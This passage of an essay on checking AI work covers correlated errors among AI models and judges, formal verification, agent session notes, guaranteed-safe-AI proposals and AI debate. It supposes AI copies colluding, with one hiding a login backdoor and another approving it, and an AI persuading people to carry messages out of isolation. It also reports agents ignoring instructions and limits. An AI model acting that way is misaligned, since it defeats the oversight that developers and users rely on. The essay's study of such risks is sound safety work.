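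Different AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that this tendency is strongest among accurate models and among those from the same developer or with the same basic design. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. As AI mistakes become harder to spot, people are likely to depend more on AI reviewers, but those reviewers are also more likely to share the mistakes.

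A kernel is not a language model and does not share these blind spots, so they matter little for the steps of a formal proof but more for its statements. In the Tsinghua project, one agent translated each theorem into Lean and another compared the translation with the source without seeing the first agent's reasoning. This was a sensible precaution, but if the two agents ran on similar models, they could still misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

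Group theorists also had little to gain from deceiving one another. An AI agent might pursue a goal that its developers did not intend, and its copies would then probably pursue the same goal. Unlike dishonest mathematicians, who would have had to conspire, the copies might act together without communicating. For instance, one copy could add a hidden password to a login program, and another could recognize the trick and approve the change.

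None of the experiments described here found anything like this, but a good checking method should not depend on the agents' honesty. A kernel does not depend on it, but the specification still has to rule out the harm. A login program with a hidden password might never crash, so it could pass the test that Anthropic and Theorem applied to the 123 libraries. It would fail only if someone had also asked for a proof that nobody can log in without the right password.

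### Two kinds of forgetting

The group theorists who proved the classification forgot details over decades, retired and died. An AI agent loses its working knowledge much sooner, because it can keep only a limited amount of text in view and a new session starts without memory of the last. No group theorist saved every attempt, message and failed idea, but software can do this for agents.

*Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) describes a project that faced this problem. Over 70 days and 1,595 sessions, agents proved that parts of liblzma, another compression library, handle memory safely. In each session, they left notes for later ones. People kept control of the *function contracts*, which state what each piece of code may assume and what it must deliver. A new agent could therefore work from the contract, the notes and a proof assistant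 that reported any failed step, without knowing why an earlier agent had chosen a particular proof. The agents completed 22 proofs without leaving gaps.

Mason's colleagues had no such help. A proof assistant would have listed the lemmas missing from his typescript at once.

An agent that keeps records may not use them. Kirgis's agents kept research logs and could check how much time and money they had left. Yet they ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore, left more than half their credit for using the model unspent, and submitted papers that exceeded the page limit. Complete logs of thousands of sessions would also be too long for a person to read, like the three gigabytes that the Kepler referees could not finish checking. Logs are most useful when a program can compare them with the final claims, as in the integrity check on the 135 papers.

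### Proofs about AI systems

In their 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed extending formal guarantees to AI systems themselves. Their approach has three parts. A *world model* describes how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification in that model. Suppose an AI controls a power grid. The world model would describe the power stations, lines and demand, and the specification might require that no line ever carries more than its safe load. Engineers would let the AI carry out a plan only if the plan came with a proof that it met this requirement.

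This resembles Flyspeck's use of certificates for linear programs. A verifier could check the proofs of a far more capable AI, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one.

Critics doubt that anyone can build an accurate enough world model for the most serious dangers. Engineers understand power lines well, but proving that a new molecule is harmless would require a model of the human body that nobody has. If the model is wrong, even a flawless proof may be no guide to what will happen. Keles makes a related point about ordinary software. A database has a fairly clear definition of correctness, but the closer a program is to its users, the harder it is to define correct behavior.

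The work on Signal and the 123 libraries has greatly weakened another objection from 2024, that proofs about real systems would cost too much. It has not answered the objection about world models, because both projects used models of processors, which engineers design to follow exact rules. For now, formal guarantees are therefore more promising for the software around an AI system than for everything the system does. For example, a proof could establish that a program isolating an AI from the internet forwards no messages. The proof would not cover hardware faults or people whom the AI persuades to carry a message for it.

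### AIs that check one another

Where no exact specification exists, AI developers often have other AIs check the work. The simplest method is to ask several models and count votes, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. They measured the correlation between the errors of ten AI judges. It would be 0 if the judges erred independently and 1 if they always erred together, and the average for a pair was 0.21. A standard formula for averages gives the number of independent judges that would be as informative as n judges with this correlation:

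n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × 0.21).

For ten judges this is 10 ÷ 2.89, or about 3.5, which matches the reported figure. Adding more judges would not help much. A thousand would be equivalent to about 4.7 independent judges, and no number would count as more than 1 ÷ 0.21, or about 4.8.

Using a different type of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with systems built to make decisions, and finds that both tend to err in the same places. One possible reason is that both take the scoring rules literally, while human graders follow conventions that nobody has written down. If so, the judges lack tacit knowledge, much as a newcomer reading the classification's papers does.

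In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more ambitious method, in which two AIs debate a question and a person decides who is right. If one AI gives a long argument containing a mistake, the other can point to the faulty part, then to a smaller part of that, until the judge has only one step to check. If each round halved the part in dispute, 31 rounds would be enough to reach any one of the 1.3 billion kernel steps behind the text of the Kepler proof.

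This method works only if the critic knows which half contains the mistake. Conway and Wales could not find the faulty step in their one-page disproof of the Rudvalis group's existence, so in a debate they would have lost to a false argument. Two AIs with similar training may also overlook the same mistake, so that neither challenges it.

Trying to prove a result again is more demanding than reading its proof. Anthropic describes how Claude found a new result while working on a problem about the Riemann zeta function. Claude had other agents review the proofs, look for counterexamples, search 54 papers for earlier versions of the result and prove it again from scratch. It then recommended that a human number theorist check the work, and two of Anthropic's mathematicians examined it. An agent that starts from scratch is less likely to repeat a mistake in the first agent's argument, though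 it may still share its mistaken assumptions.

Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing AI judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to measure how accurate they are and which mistakes they share. Kirgis's AI reviewer needed a test like this, because its fifteen rejections would mean very little if it would also have rejected excellent papers. Developers could also plant known errors in code or proofs and count how many the reviewers find. For long research projects, though, the trusted answers usually have to come from experts who can spend days on each example.
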